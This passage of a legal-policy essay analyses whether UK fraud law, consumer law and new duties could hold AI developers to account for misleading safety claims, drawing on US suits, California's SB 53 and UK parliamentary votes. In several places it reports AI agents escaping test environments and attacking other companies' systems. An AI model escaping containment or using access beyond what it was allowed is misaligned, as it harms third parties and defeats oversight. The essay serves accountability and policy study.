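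The finance-style duty fits this variant best. The regulator could produce the expert's complaint and show that the senior manager did nothing about it. Whether he suspected the truth or forgot the complaint would affect the size of the penalty more than the finding against him.

### Variant C: everyone believes the statement

When the two launch dates came too close, an internal team spent an afternoon asking each model 200 standard questions. A university researcher who advised the company one day a month read the results. Staff came to regard this as testing by outside experts because the researcher was an expert and did not work there full-time. The belief was convenient, since a proper outside test would have delayed each launch by three weeks, but nobody doubted it.

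Nobody has committed fraud on these facts. In the LIBOR appeals, the UK Supreme Court judged honesty partly by how a speaker understands the words and expects others to understand them. The staff think their words are true, and it has not occurred to them that a customer would imagine something more thorough. The company therefore had no fraud to prevent, and section 250 could matter only if a senior manager had committed another offence that does not require dishonesty.

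One employee's knowledge could change this result, though. Suppose a marketing employee writes to a colleague that customers will assume an independent laboratory did the work, then includes the statement in the bid to win the contract. That employee knows the statement may mislead. If a jury also found the employee dishonest, there would be an underlying fraud, and the company would have to prove that it had reasonable procedures to prevent it.

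Only the finance-style duty could apply if nobody noticed the problem. The regulator would have to show that the statement was inaccurate, judged by what a reader would take "outside experts" to mean, and that the head of safety was responsible for it. The regulator would then consider what a reasonable person in his job would have done. He could have found out in ten minutes who carried out the check, how long it took and whether that person could have stopped the launch. If he never asked, sincerely believing the statement would not excuse him. If he had written a definition of "outside expert" and had an independent reviewer confirm that the check met it, those might count as reasonable steps even though the reviewer was wrong.

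This duty applies only in regulated financial firms, so no AI developer is under it for its safety representations today. If the developer's customer is a bank, a senior manager at the bank who relied on the developer's statement without checking it could be penalised, as Carlos Abarca was for trusting TSB's supplier, but the developer's head of safety, who approved the statement, could not.

### Variant D: a sincere promise, later dropped

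A promise is a statement about the speaker's intentions. If the developer intended to have every future model tested when it made the promise, the statement was true, and changing its mind later did not make it false. Breaking the promise might be a breach of contract if testing was a term of the customer's contract, but that is a civil matter.

A promise that was honest when made is harder to judge once the developer stops intending to keep it. In *DPP v Ray* (1973), a diner ordered a meal intending to pay, changed his mind after eating it, and stayed at the table until the waiter had left the room. The House of Lords held that by sitting there he continued to represent that he would pay, and so deceived the waiter even though his order had been honest. By the same reasoning, a developer that drops its testing policy in May but leaves the promise to test on its sales page in June may still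 be making that promise.

But someone must still be dishonest. If the page stayed up because everyone forgot about it, there is no fraud. If the sales director knew about the change and sent customers a link to the page, the case becomes much like variant A. Section 250 would probably apply too, because a sales director is likely to be a senior manager.

The effect of a finance-style duty would depend on the wording of the rule behind it. If statements only had to be accurate when made, the rule would not cover a promise that the developer sincerely made and later abandoned. It would cover that promise if statements had to stay accurate for as long as customers could read them, and the head of safety would then need a system for finding and correcting old promises.

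### Claims addressed to the public

Fraud requires the speaker to intend the statement itself to cause a gain or loss of money or other property. The link between the statement and the money is obvious in the energy company's case, but less obvious when the same sentence appears on a website.

A safety claim next to a "subscribe" button is plainly meant to sell subscriptions, and one in a presentation to investors is meant to raise capital. Intent to gain is harder to prove for a statement to a parliamentary committee. The developer may hope to avoid expensive regulation, and keeping money one already has counts as a gain, but a jury would have to be sure that the speaker was thinking of costs and not just of the company's reputation. An engineer who repeats the claim on social media to impress other engineers has probably not committed fraud.

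Safety staff's work is usually less directly tied to revenue than sales staff's. Many people at AI companies own shares in their employer, which gives them a motive to exaggerate, but owning shares does not prove that they meant a particular statement to raise the shares' value. Section 199 has a broader test, under which the benefit to the company need not be financial, but this does not solve the problem because the prosecutor must first prove the individual's fraud.

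### The word "safe"

Anyone with the release log and the experts' reports can tell whether the statement in the invented case is true. "Our models are safe" is harder to judge, because people disagree about how much risk is acceptable and how to measure it.

A speaker can commit fraud by calling a model safe without believing that it is, and an opinion can also imply facts. In *Smith v Land and House Property Corporation* (1884), a civil case, the seller of a hotel described its tenant as "most desirable" although he was behind with the rent. The Court of Appeal held that when a speaker knows the facts much better than the listener, a stated opinion often implies that those facts justify it.

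AI developers are usually in that position. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes developers' safety practices and testing as so opaque that outsiders find it difficult or impossible to check their claims. A court might therefore decide that "safe" implies some competent testing. But to convict anyone, a prosecutor would still have to prove that the speaker knew the implied claim might be untrue.

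Vague claims are therefore safer for the developer than precise ones. Publishing the name of each outside tester and the date of each test helps customers, but it also gives a prosecutor specific claims to disprove. A company that says only that it takes safety seriously avoids that risk but tells customers nothing useful.

### The head of safety's seniority

Whether a head of safety counts as a senior manager depends on the job, which varies between companies. One who can stop a launch probably qualifies, because they have a significant role in decisions about the developer's main activity. If they only write reports that the chief executive may ignore, they look more like an adviser. The evidence would include who signed off past releases and whether the company had ever delayed one on their advice.

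Under the senior manager rule, a developer that gives its head of safety real power makes it easier for a prosecutor to attribute his crimes to the company. That would be a bad reason to weaken the post, particularly as a large developer could still be guilty of failing to prevent his fraud if he were only an adviser.

A head of safety seems to act well within their authority when confirming to a customer how the company tests its models. O'Melveny recommends that businesses identify their senior managers, including those abroad who are involved in UK operations, and train them in the relevant offences.

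### Small laboratories

An AI laboratory can be very influential with few staff and little revenue. Suppose one has 90 employees, a turnover of £12 million and £300 million of investors' money in the bank. That money is enough to meet the balance sheet condition, but the laboratory fails the conditions for staff and turnover, so the failure-to-prevent offence does not apply to it.

If the laboratory's turnover rose above £36 million, it would meet two of the three conditions and be covered by the offence from the following financial year, even if it hired nobody. The turnover threshold falls in proportion when a financial year is shorter than 12 months, so a new laboratory whose first accounts cover six months meets the condition with turnover above £18 million. The offence can also cover a small laboratory that belongs to a large technology group, but an investor with a minority stake will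 not usually count as a parent.

Section 250 applies to organisations of any size. In a laboratory of 90 people, the head of safety probably works closely with the founders and helps to run the business, so his fraud would probably make the laboratory guilty too.

### American developers

Many leading AI developers are American. Section 199 also covers foreign companies, and their worldwide turnover and staff both count towards the size test, so whether it applies to them depends on the fraud's link to the UK.

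If the evaluation lead worked in San Francisco and signed the same statement for the British energy company, the case would have a strong UK link because the victim's loss would be there. If she signed it for a customer in Texas, there would be no UK link. A statement on a website is harder to link to the UK because people can read it anywhere. A prosecutor would want evidence that British customers had paid after reading it, or that the developer was targeting them.

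Section 250's exception for crimes that take place wholly abroad is unlikely to protect a developer that defrauds a British buyer. O'Melveny warns that the section may cover activities abroad that are directed at British customers. Getting evidence may be a bigger obstacle than the exception, because most of the emails and witnesses that could show what the evaluation lead knew would be in California.

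### The American suits against OpenAI

American states have begun to challenge safety claims in court, mostly without relying on criminal fraud. Florida sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in June 2026. Eight more states followed on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims* reports a similar suit by Texas.

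*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the eight October suits mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded safety claims about harmful products. The states allege that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged delusions and helped with violence and suicide. They object particularly to what OpenAI told parents and to its description of the product as "trustworthy and reliable". Arkansas is seeking $10,000 per violation and a pause in the testing of advanced models, according to *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety* (Stan, 2026).

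The states allege that OpenAI did not fulfil a pledge to devote more of its computing power to safety research, which in English law would raise the questions in variant D of the invented case. They also rely on whistleblowers to argue that OpenAI should be aware of the dangers. That argument would not be enough by itself in an English fraud trial, because a prosecutor has to prove that a particular person actually knew a statement might be untrue.

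OpenAI told reporters that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and would keep adding safeguards, although "no system can be perfect", according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, adds that outside experts review its policies and its models' behaviour, and that users under 18 need a parent's permission. These points are more relevant to whether the product is reasonably safe than to whether any particular statement was accurate when OpenAI made it.

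The states sued separately so that each could use its own consumer fraud act, as Iowa's attorney general explained in Opsahl (2026), *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*. Despite the name, such acts often do not require proof that anyone meant to deceive. Idaho's covers a business that knew, or with due care should have known, that it was misleading people. Some prohibitions in Arkansas's act apply only to a business that acts knowingly, but the act also has a general ban on deceptive practices. What a state must prove about a company's state of mind therefore depends on the provision it uses. Under a standard like Idaho's, a company could be liable on the facts of variant C.

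Florida's suit combines claims that require different states of mind. Its ten counts include strict liability, negligence, gross negligence, public nuisance, deceptive trade practices and fraudulent misrepresentation, according to the ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. Strict liability requires no fault, and negligence requires only a lack of proper care. Fraudulent misrepresentation normally requires proof that the speaker knew the statement was false, so Florida could lose that count and still win others. Florida also wants the court to stop OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT as "safe", according to EPIC, an American privacy group. The court may then have to decide what "safe" means for a product that is dangerous to only a few of its users.

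California's suit, filed in November 2026, is the closest to the invented case because it concerns statements about testing. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public by saying it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. According to the complaint, AI agents escaped from a test environment that July and attacked another company's systems, and OpenAI had "ignored or missed" the warning signs.

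An English fraud prosecutor would need to establish whether someone ignored the signs or missed them. Ignoring them and repeating the assurance to win customers may be fraud, but missing them is not. California does not have to prove which happened for its claim under the state's unfair competition law, which covers statements likely to deceive the public even if no one intended to deceive. Its other claim, for public nuisance, concerns the danger from the testing more than what OpenAI said.

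### The complaint about Google's testing disclosures

The best-known complaint in Britain about an AI developer's safety claims never went to court. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google and other companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to assess the risks of their most advanced models before deploying them, taking account of outside evaluations "as appropriate", and to explain "how, if at all" outsiders such as governments were involved.

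Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public on 25 March 2025 without a safety report. According to *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, a timeline by the campaign group PauseAI, Google published its first report on 16 April and did not mention outside testing. Twelve days later it added a reference to "third party external testers" but did not name them.

That August, 63 members of the UK Parliament and the devolved legislatures signed PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), addressed to the head of Google DeepMind. It accused the company of "a troubling breach of trust". Google had explained the missing report by calling the model an "experimental" release. The signatories replied that a model has been deployed if anyone on the internet can use it, whatever the company calls it.

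*British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Google DeepMind said it was keeping its commitments. The company added that its models undergo rigorous checks during development, including by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception". Google also confirmed to *Time* that it had not given the institute access to the model before the March release, though a reader of the first statement alone might have assumed that it had.

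The parliamentarians did not have to prove anyone's state of mind, because they were not making a legal claim. PauseAI itself describes the commitments as voluntary and not enforced anywhere. Their wording would have been a serious problem for a prosecutor alleging fraud, because a company that promises to use outside evaluations "as appropriate" can decide that none is appropriate. Google's staff may also have sincerely believed that an experimental release was not a deployment, which would put them in much the same position as the staff in variant C. Google also did not say whether governments were involved, but silence is fraud only when the law requires disclosure.

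Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary promises can help American courts decide what counts as reasonable care, even when most of an industry does less. They cite a 1932 case in which a court found a tugboat owner in breach of duty for having no working radio on board, although tugboats commonly went without one. Someone harmed by an untested model could use the same argument against a developer that had promised to test it. The argument would not help a customer who was misled about the testing but suffered no harm.

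## Should AI developers have a legal duty to prevent misleading safety claims?

In variant C of the invented case, the developer's staff sincerely believed that an afternoon's internal check counted as testing by outside experts. Their statement misled customers, but nobody committed fraud. Parliament could close this gap by requiring AI developers to take reasonable steps to keep their safety claims accurate, and by penalising those that fail to do so even if nobody was dishonest.

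The case for such a duty has three premises: developers hold the evidence about their systems, rules that require proof of intent don't cover a company that believes its own misleading claims because they are convenient, and outsiders can judge whether a company checked its claims. Most objections are about how the duty would work in practice.

### Who holds the evidence

Unlike a boiler buyer, who can pay an engineer to inspect the product, someone buying access to an AI model can put questions to it but cannot see the developer's test results or the messages explaining why a test ended early. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a campaign group's model bill for American legislators, describes proving negligence in these conditions as "an impossible burden".

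Investigators can demand documents and courts can order companies to disclose them, but investigators first need a reason to look, and sometimes even the developer doesn't know what its records would show. *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) reports that after OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and attacked other companies in July 2026, Anthropic reviewed its own tests and found three intrusions that nobody had noticed. Its test environments had not been sealed "due to a misunderstanding". If Anthropic had assured a customer a month earlier that they were sealed, the assurance would have been false but apparently sincere.

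Developers might respond to a duty of accuracy by publishing less, or by keeping their claims vague, as fraud law already encourages them to do. In a discussion of *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, an online guide to a law that bans some false safety claims, one reader commented that companies already have reasons to avoid talking about catastrophic risk. The reply was that they could always have more. One answer from the discussion was that penalties for false statements do more good than harm if the law also requires companies to make detailed statements.

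Compulsory disclosure removes the option of silence. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, requires a large developer releasing a new frontier model to publish summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. Under this law, the developer in the invented case would have had to publish something about outside testing for each new model, including the two that no outside expert had tested. Without a similar requirement, a British duty of accuracy might leave customers with fewer claims, although the remaining ones would be more reliable.

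### Beliefs that nobody examined

A rule that requires proof of dishonesty favours companies that do not examine their own beliefs. Kierans and colleagues describe research which found that the governance of Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge. Serious safety problems persisted even though companies followed the formal procedures, and this could happen without anyone lying.

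AI developers have similar reasons to overlook bad news, including launch dates and competition. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) mentions a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Executives who do this may know the warnings are sound, or may have persuaded themselves that their staff are too anxious. If they later assured customers that the models were safe, a fraud prosecutor would have to prove what they believed. Under a duty to check, a regulator would only need to ask what they did about the warnings.

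A duty to check safety claims would cover false ones whether they came from lies, simple mistakes or convenient beliefs. The argument for the duty therefore does not depend on how common each cause is, which is hard to know.

If the law made one executive answerable for false safety claims, even when that person had acted honestly, a developer could appoint someone with no power over launches or publicity and dismiss them when a claim turned out to be false. The regime in finance reduces this risk by requiring regulators to approve the person and by judging managers on what they could reasonably have done. American criminal law has a comparable safeguard. Slabe cites Supreme Court cases from 1943 and 1975 that upheld the convictions of senior officers for their employees' violations but allowed a defence for officers who were powerless to prevent them.

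An accountable executive at an AI developer would therefore need access to test results and the power to block statements. If the chief executive overruled a written objection, the objection would protect the person who made it and count against the chief executive.

### What an outsider can judge

A regulator can find out whether anyone checked a claim against the test reports, how long the check took, and whether the person checking could have stopped publication, but it cannot observe what anyone believed.

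Critics can reply that no settled practice determines which checks are reasonable. Two competent evaluators may disagree about whether a test shows that a model cannot help someone make a biological weapon. There are also few people to do the checking. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, concludes that no healthy market in independent verification exists. California legislators once planned to delay one of SB 53's requirements until 2030 so that the "nascent industry of AI auditors" could grow, according to an analysis for the State Assembly, but the final Act does not require developers to be audited.

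This objection is strong against a duty to make models safe, but weaker against a duty to describe them accurately. In the invented case, checking the claim about outside experts required little more than comparing dates. The claim that a model cannot help someone make a weapon is much harder to verify, but a reviewer who did not run the tests can still compare the wording with the results. If the tests covered only some kinds of weapon, the reviewer can insist that the statement include that limit.

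Other industries already keep the necessary records. Kierans and colleagues point to the aviation standard DO-178C, which requires manufacturers to document software throughout its life so that authorities can trace and audit their work. An AI developer could keep a similar register that links each public safety claim to its evidence and names the person who checked it. A court could judge whether the register was adequate without deciding how dangerous the model was.

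Another objection is that a manager's duty in finance depends on the firm having broken some other rule, and no British regulator has a rulebook for AI developers. But a duty of accuracy needs only one such rule, that a developer must not make materially misleading statements about safety. California and the UK both have laws based on this kind of rule, though neither covers every safety claim.

### California's ban on false statements

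California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025. It bars developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing these risks, follow it, and not make any such statement about their compliance with it.

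SB 53's ban exempts a statement only if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable at the time. In variant C, the staff acted in good faith, but it was probably unreasonable to describe an afternoon's internal check as testing by outside experts. As worded, the ban therefore covers statements based on a sincere but convenient belief, which English fraud law does not. The Act does not specify who must prove that a statement was reasonable.

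It also covers part of variant D, in which the developer makes a sincere promise and later drops it. A large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. If the developer breaks a promise in the framework without changing the framework, it can be penalised for that alone.

The penalties are small. According to the California State Assembly, amendments cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million and added the exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year. Only the state's Attorney General can seek a penalty. The penalty section covers only large developers, so a smaller developer that makes a false statement breaks the Act but can't be fined under it.

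The definition of catastrophic risk also excludes many claims. It covers single incidents, such as those involving weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control, that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A false statement about how a chatbot treats suicidal teenagers would usually not qualify. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the Act did not cover OpenAI's July incident either. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, has since asked California to strengthen it, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

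Opinions differ on whether the state can detect false statements. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describes an approach that relies on companies' expertise while giving public bodies the power to verify their claims, but accepts that California needs to strengthen its evaluation capacity. ARI (2025), in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard*, objects that SB 53 has no way to verify that companies keep their commitments and no standard for judging whether the commitments are good enough.

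Employees may partly fill this gap. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that they can report false statements about a developer's framework. But the Act's own protection covers only staff responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents. The evaluation lead's team would qualify, while a marketing employee who noticed that customers would misunderstand "outside experts" would probably have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

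*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American think tank AEI, notes that New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. It describes mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

### British consumer law

The UK already punishes some misleading claims without proof of intent or dishonesty. The consumer protection rules in the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, which took effect in April 2025, make it an offence for a business to give consumers false or misleading information that is likely to change an average consumer's decision about a purchase.

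The business has a defence if it took all reasonable precautions and the breach resulted from something such as a mistake or another person's act. This closely resembles the defence Tesco used over its washing powder in 1971. The Competition and Markets Authority, which enforces consumer law, can also fine a business up to 10% of its worldwide turnover without going to court.

A developer that puts a false safety claim next to a "subscribe" button may therefore already be liable, even if everyone at the company believes the claim. Separate regulations from 2008 prohibit misleading advertising to businesses and might cover the hypothetical developer's bid to the energy company.

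But these laws protect buyers, and a statement to a parliamentary committee is not normally meant to sell anything. A claim about testing a model for biological weapons risks may have no effect on whether an average consumer pays for help with emails. Governments rely on such claims when they decide whether to regulate, and people who never use the product may suffer if the claims are wrong. A new duty would add most if it covered what developers tell governments and the public.

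### The 2026 votes in Parliament

During debate on the bill that became the Crime and Policing Act 2026, Baroness Kidron, an independent peer, proposed an amendment making it a crime to supply a chatbot that produces certain harmful material. LBC's Danielle de Wolfe reported that the House of Lords backed the amendment by 203 votes to 148, and that it also covered suppliers that had not assessed their chatbot for these risks or had failed to mitigate risks they found.

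For adult users, the amendments covered material promoting terrorism, violence or threats to national security or public safety, according to the law firm RPC's summary, *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* (2026). For children, they also covered material such as pornography and encouragement of suicide. Offenders could have faced up to five years in prison.

The Commons rejected the proposal on 14 April, according to Figueiredo's *UK lawmakers back liability for tech execs, scale back AI chatbots proposal* (2026). Two days later the Lords voted by 121 to 115 not to insist on the amendments (UK Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill*, 2026). The government preferred to bring chatbots under the Online Safety Act 2023, which regulates online platforms, and the new Act gives ministers the power to do so. Stephenson Harwood's *AI chatbots facing tighter rules under new laws*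 notes that companies breaching the 2023 Act face penalties of up to 10% of global revenue. Kidron had complained that this very broad power was "not matched by substance" (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2026).

MPs did support personal liability for technology executives in a narrower area. Under the final Act, platforms must remove intimate images shared without consent within 48 hours of being notified, and executives face new liability risks, according to MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026). In New Law Journal's *Making tech execs criminally liable* (2026), the lawyer Henrietta Ronson expected faster compliance but noted that many of the relevant decision-makers are outside the UK. The same difficulty would arise with a named executive at an American AI developer.

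Neither proposal was about what companies say, so the votes are only indirect evidence of how Parliament would treat a duty of accuracy. But it is much easier to check whether a company met a 48-hour deadline than whether a developer adequately mitigated the risk that a chatbot would produce dangerous material. A duty to compare claims with records is more like the deadline in this respect.

### Four ways to write the duty

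Parliament could choose among at least four designs, or combine them.

| Design | What the authorities must prove | Defence | Sincere false claim that harms nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure to prevent misleading claims | Someone acting for the developer made a materially misleading safety claim to benefit it | Reasonable procedures | Covered |
| Duty to verify | The developer published a safety claim without properly checking it | Reasonable procedures that failed on this occasion | Covered if the check was inadequate |
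| Named executive | The developer broke a rule on accuracy in the executive's area, and the executive did not take reasonable steps | None needed, because the regulator must prove the failure | Covered if the executive's steps fell short |
| Offence tied to harm | The developer's AI system caused serious harm | Reasonable precautions and due diligence | Not covered |

A new failure-to-prevent offence would be the closest option to existing law. It would work like failure to prevent fraud, except that the person who made the claim would not have to be dishonest. This would solve variant C, but the company would rely more on its defence. Under the fraud offence, the prosecutor must prove serious wrongdoing by an employee before the company has to prove anything. Under the new offence, the prosecutor might prove only an engineer's honest mistake, and a company that had lost its records could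 then be convicted. A civil penalty would suit such cases better, and conviction could remain for companies whose staff lied.

A developer would breach a duty to verify by publishing a claim without a proper check. The duty could apply even if the claim turned out to be true, which would reduce the role of luck. Two developers might each announce, without checking, that outside experts had tested all their models, and only one of them might be right. Both would have behaved equally badly, but a rule against false statements would apply only to the one that was wrong. However, a duty to verify would require developers to document many harmless statements. The law could limit this by covering only specified subjects, such as who tested a model, what the tests found and which safeguards are in use.

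This duty would also need a defence based on procedures. If an employee bypassed a good system and published a misleading claim on social media, for example, the developer could defend itself by showing that it trained its staff, monitored what they published and corrected the claim quickly. The regulator could check for cosmetic compliance, where a system exists only on paper, by asking for the evidence behind 20 claims chosen at random.

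A rule naming an accountable executive could not work alone, because there must be a duty for the executive to be accountable for. It could make a duty to verify harder to ignore, as Mills argued that personal accountability does for the rules in finance. ARI's blueprint would make each developer name an officer responsible for its safety framework. It would also require developers to file confidential reports on how far AI automates their research, with penalties for knowingly false statements but protection for companies that correct their own errors in good faith. Similar protection would be sensible for public claims, because without it a developer that discovers a mistake has a reason not to correct it.

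### An offence tied to harm

Slabe proposes punishing developers for what their AI systems do, whatever the developers have said. The proposal starts from OpenAI's July incident, in which AI broke into other companies' systems. People who did this would have committed crimes, but an AI system is not a legal person and cannot have a guilty mind. English law attributes a senior manager's crime to the company, but here there may have been no such crime. Hugging Face, one of the companies attacked, worked with OpenAI to repair the damage instead of suing.

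Under the proposal, the prosecutor would have to prove that an AI system's conduct caused harm above a threshold set by law, and that the defendant had developed and deployed the system. Deployment would include internal use, so a company could be liable even if the system was still in testing. The company would avoid conviction if it proved it had taken reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence. Slabe took this structure from section 199 and describes the result as "in substance" a negligence offence in which the company has to prove that it took care.

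Slabe considers two alternatives. The first, by the legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis, would treat an AI system's acts as those of the company that controls the system and benefits from the acts, much as American law attributes an employee's acts to the employer. Slabe objects that this would ignore the company's precautions and require courts to infer a state of mind from patterns of harmful behaviour. The second is strict liability, which Slabe thinks may suit claims for compensation but not serious crimes. Convicting a company that had done everything right would weaken the condemnation a conviction is supposed to express, and might deter useful work.

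The harm-based offence has an advantage over a duty about claims because a developer cannot avoid it by saying less. It also protects people who never read the developer's statements.

The offence would be an incomplete remedy for false claims, though, because a developer could mislead governments for years without committing it, provided that its systems caused no serious harm. A prosecution after a catastrophe would come too late for the victims. The lack of settled practice would also be a bigger problem here, because a jury would have to decide which precautions against an escaping AI system were reasonable, not just whether someone had checked a statement. A careful company could reasonably worry about having to prove that it was careful when experts disagree about what that requires, although Slabe writes that a responsible laboratory "would have little to worry about".

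Slabe expects few convictions but hopes that the offence would change how companies behave. The bribery and tax offences give only limited support for that hope. The two approaches could still work together. If a developer had claimed that it tested models under constant oversight, a prosecutor could use the claim as evidence of the precautions the developer considered reasonable, and then show that the developer had not taken them.

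### Who would set the standard

Most of these designs depend on a standard of reasonable procedures. One source for that standard might be the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the accord's four layers: internal controls on models, an internal team to check the controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee them all. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices.

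The accord originally had no deadlines. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that each company has now agreed that by 31 December 2026 it will form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aims to have its board committee meet to review compliance. The pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

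These standards could help a court even without legal force. If all six companies required an independent check before a launch, a seventh without one would find it harder to argue that its procedures were reasonable. But the accord is mainly about how models behave, and a company may control its models well while describing them inaccurately. The standards would have to cover public statements too to be useful for a duty of accuracy. An auditor who already examines the controls could easily compare them with the company's published claims about them.

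Companies could also set themselves an easy standard and hire lenient auditors. Under ARI's blueprint, the government would set the minimum standards and carry out the first examinations. Private verifiers could join later, and developers would pay the verifiers' fees into a fund run by the regulator. The blueprint would also limit the share of a verifier's income that could come from one developer. In the final phase, the government would choose one of the two verifiers for each area of risk.

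Another possibility is a self-regulatory body like FINRA, the private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under a government agency's supervision. Google and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have called for something similar for AI. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) argues that industry can write technical rules faster and with more expertise than a government department. Such a body could also afford its staff, who Thomas expects would each cost about $1 million a year.

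Thomas's design has several protections against industry capture. Independent members would outnumber industry members on the board. The supervising agency could request a rule by a deadline and write its own if the body's proposal was inadequate. Examiners would inspect developers' practices, and safety officers who sign off on evaluations might need a licence from the body. Licensed officers might find it easier to refuse to approve a false claim, because their licence would still be valid at another company.

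Thomas also expects developers to want their rivals scrutinised. This seems especially likely for safety claims, since a company that paid for outside tests loses business to one that only pretends to have had them. But all of these companies benefit from a standard that is cheap to meet, so independent members and a supervisor are still needed.

An American body's rules would not bind a British court, and Congress would have to legislate to make membership compulsory. As a smaller first step, Parliament could require the UK government to publish guidance on checking safety claims, as it did for fraud prevention. The guidance could draw on the American companies' standards where they are good enough. It could begin with claims about who tested a model and when, because those can be checked without agreeing on what makes a model safe.
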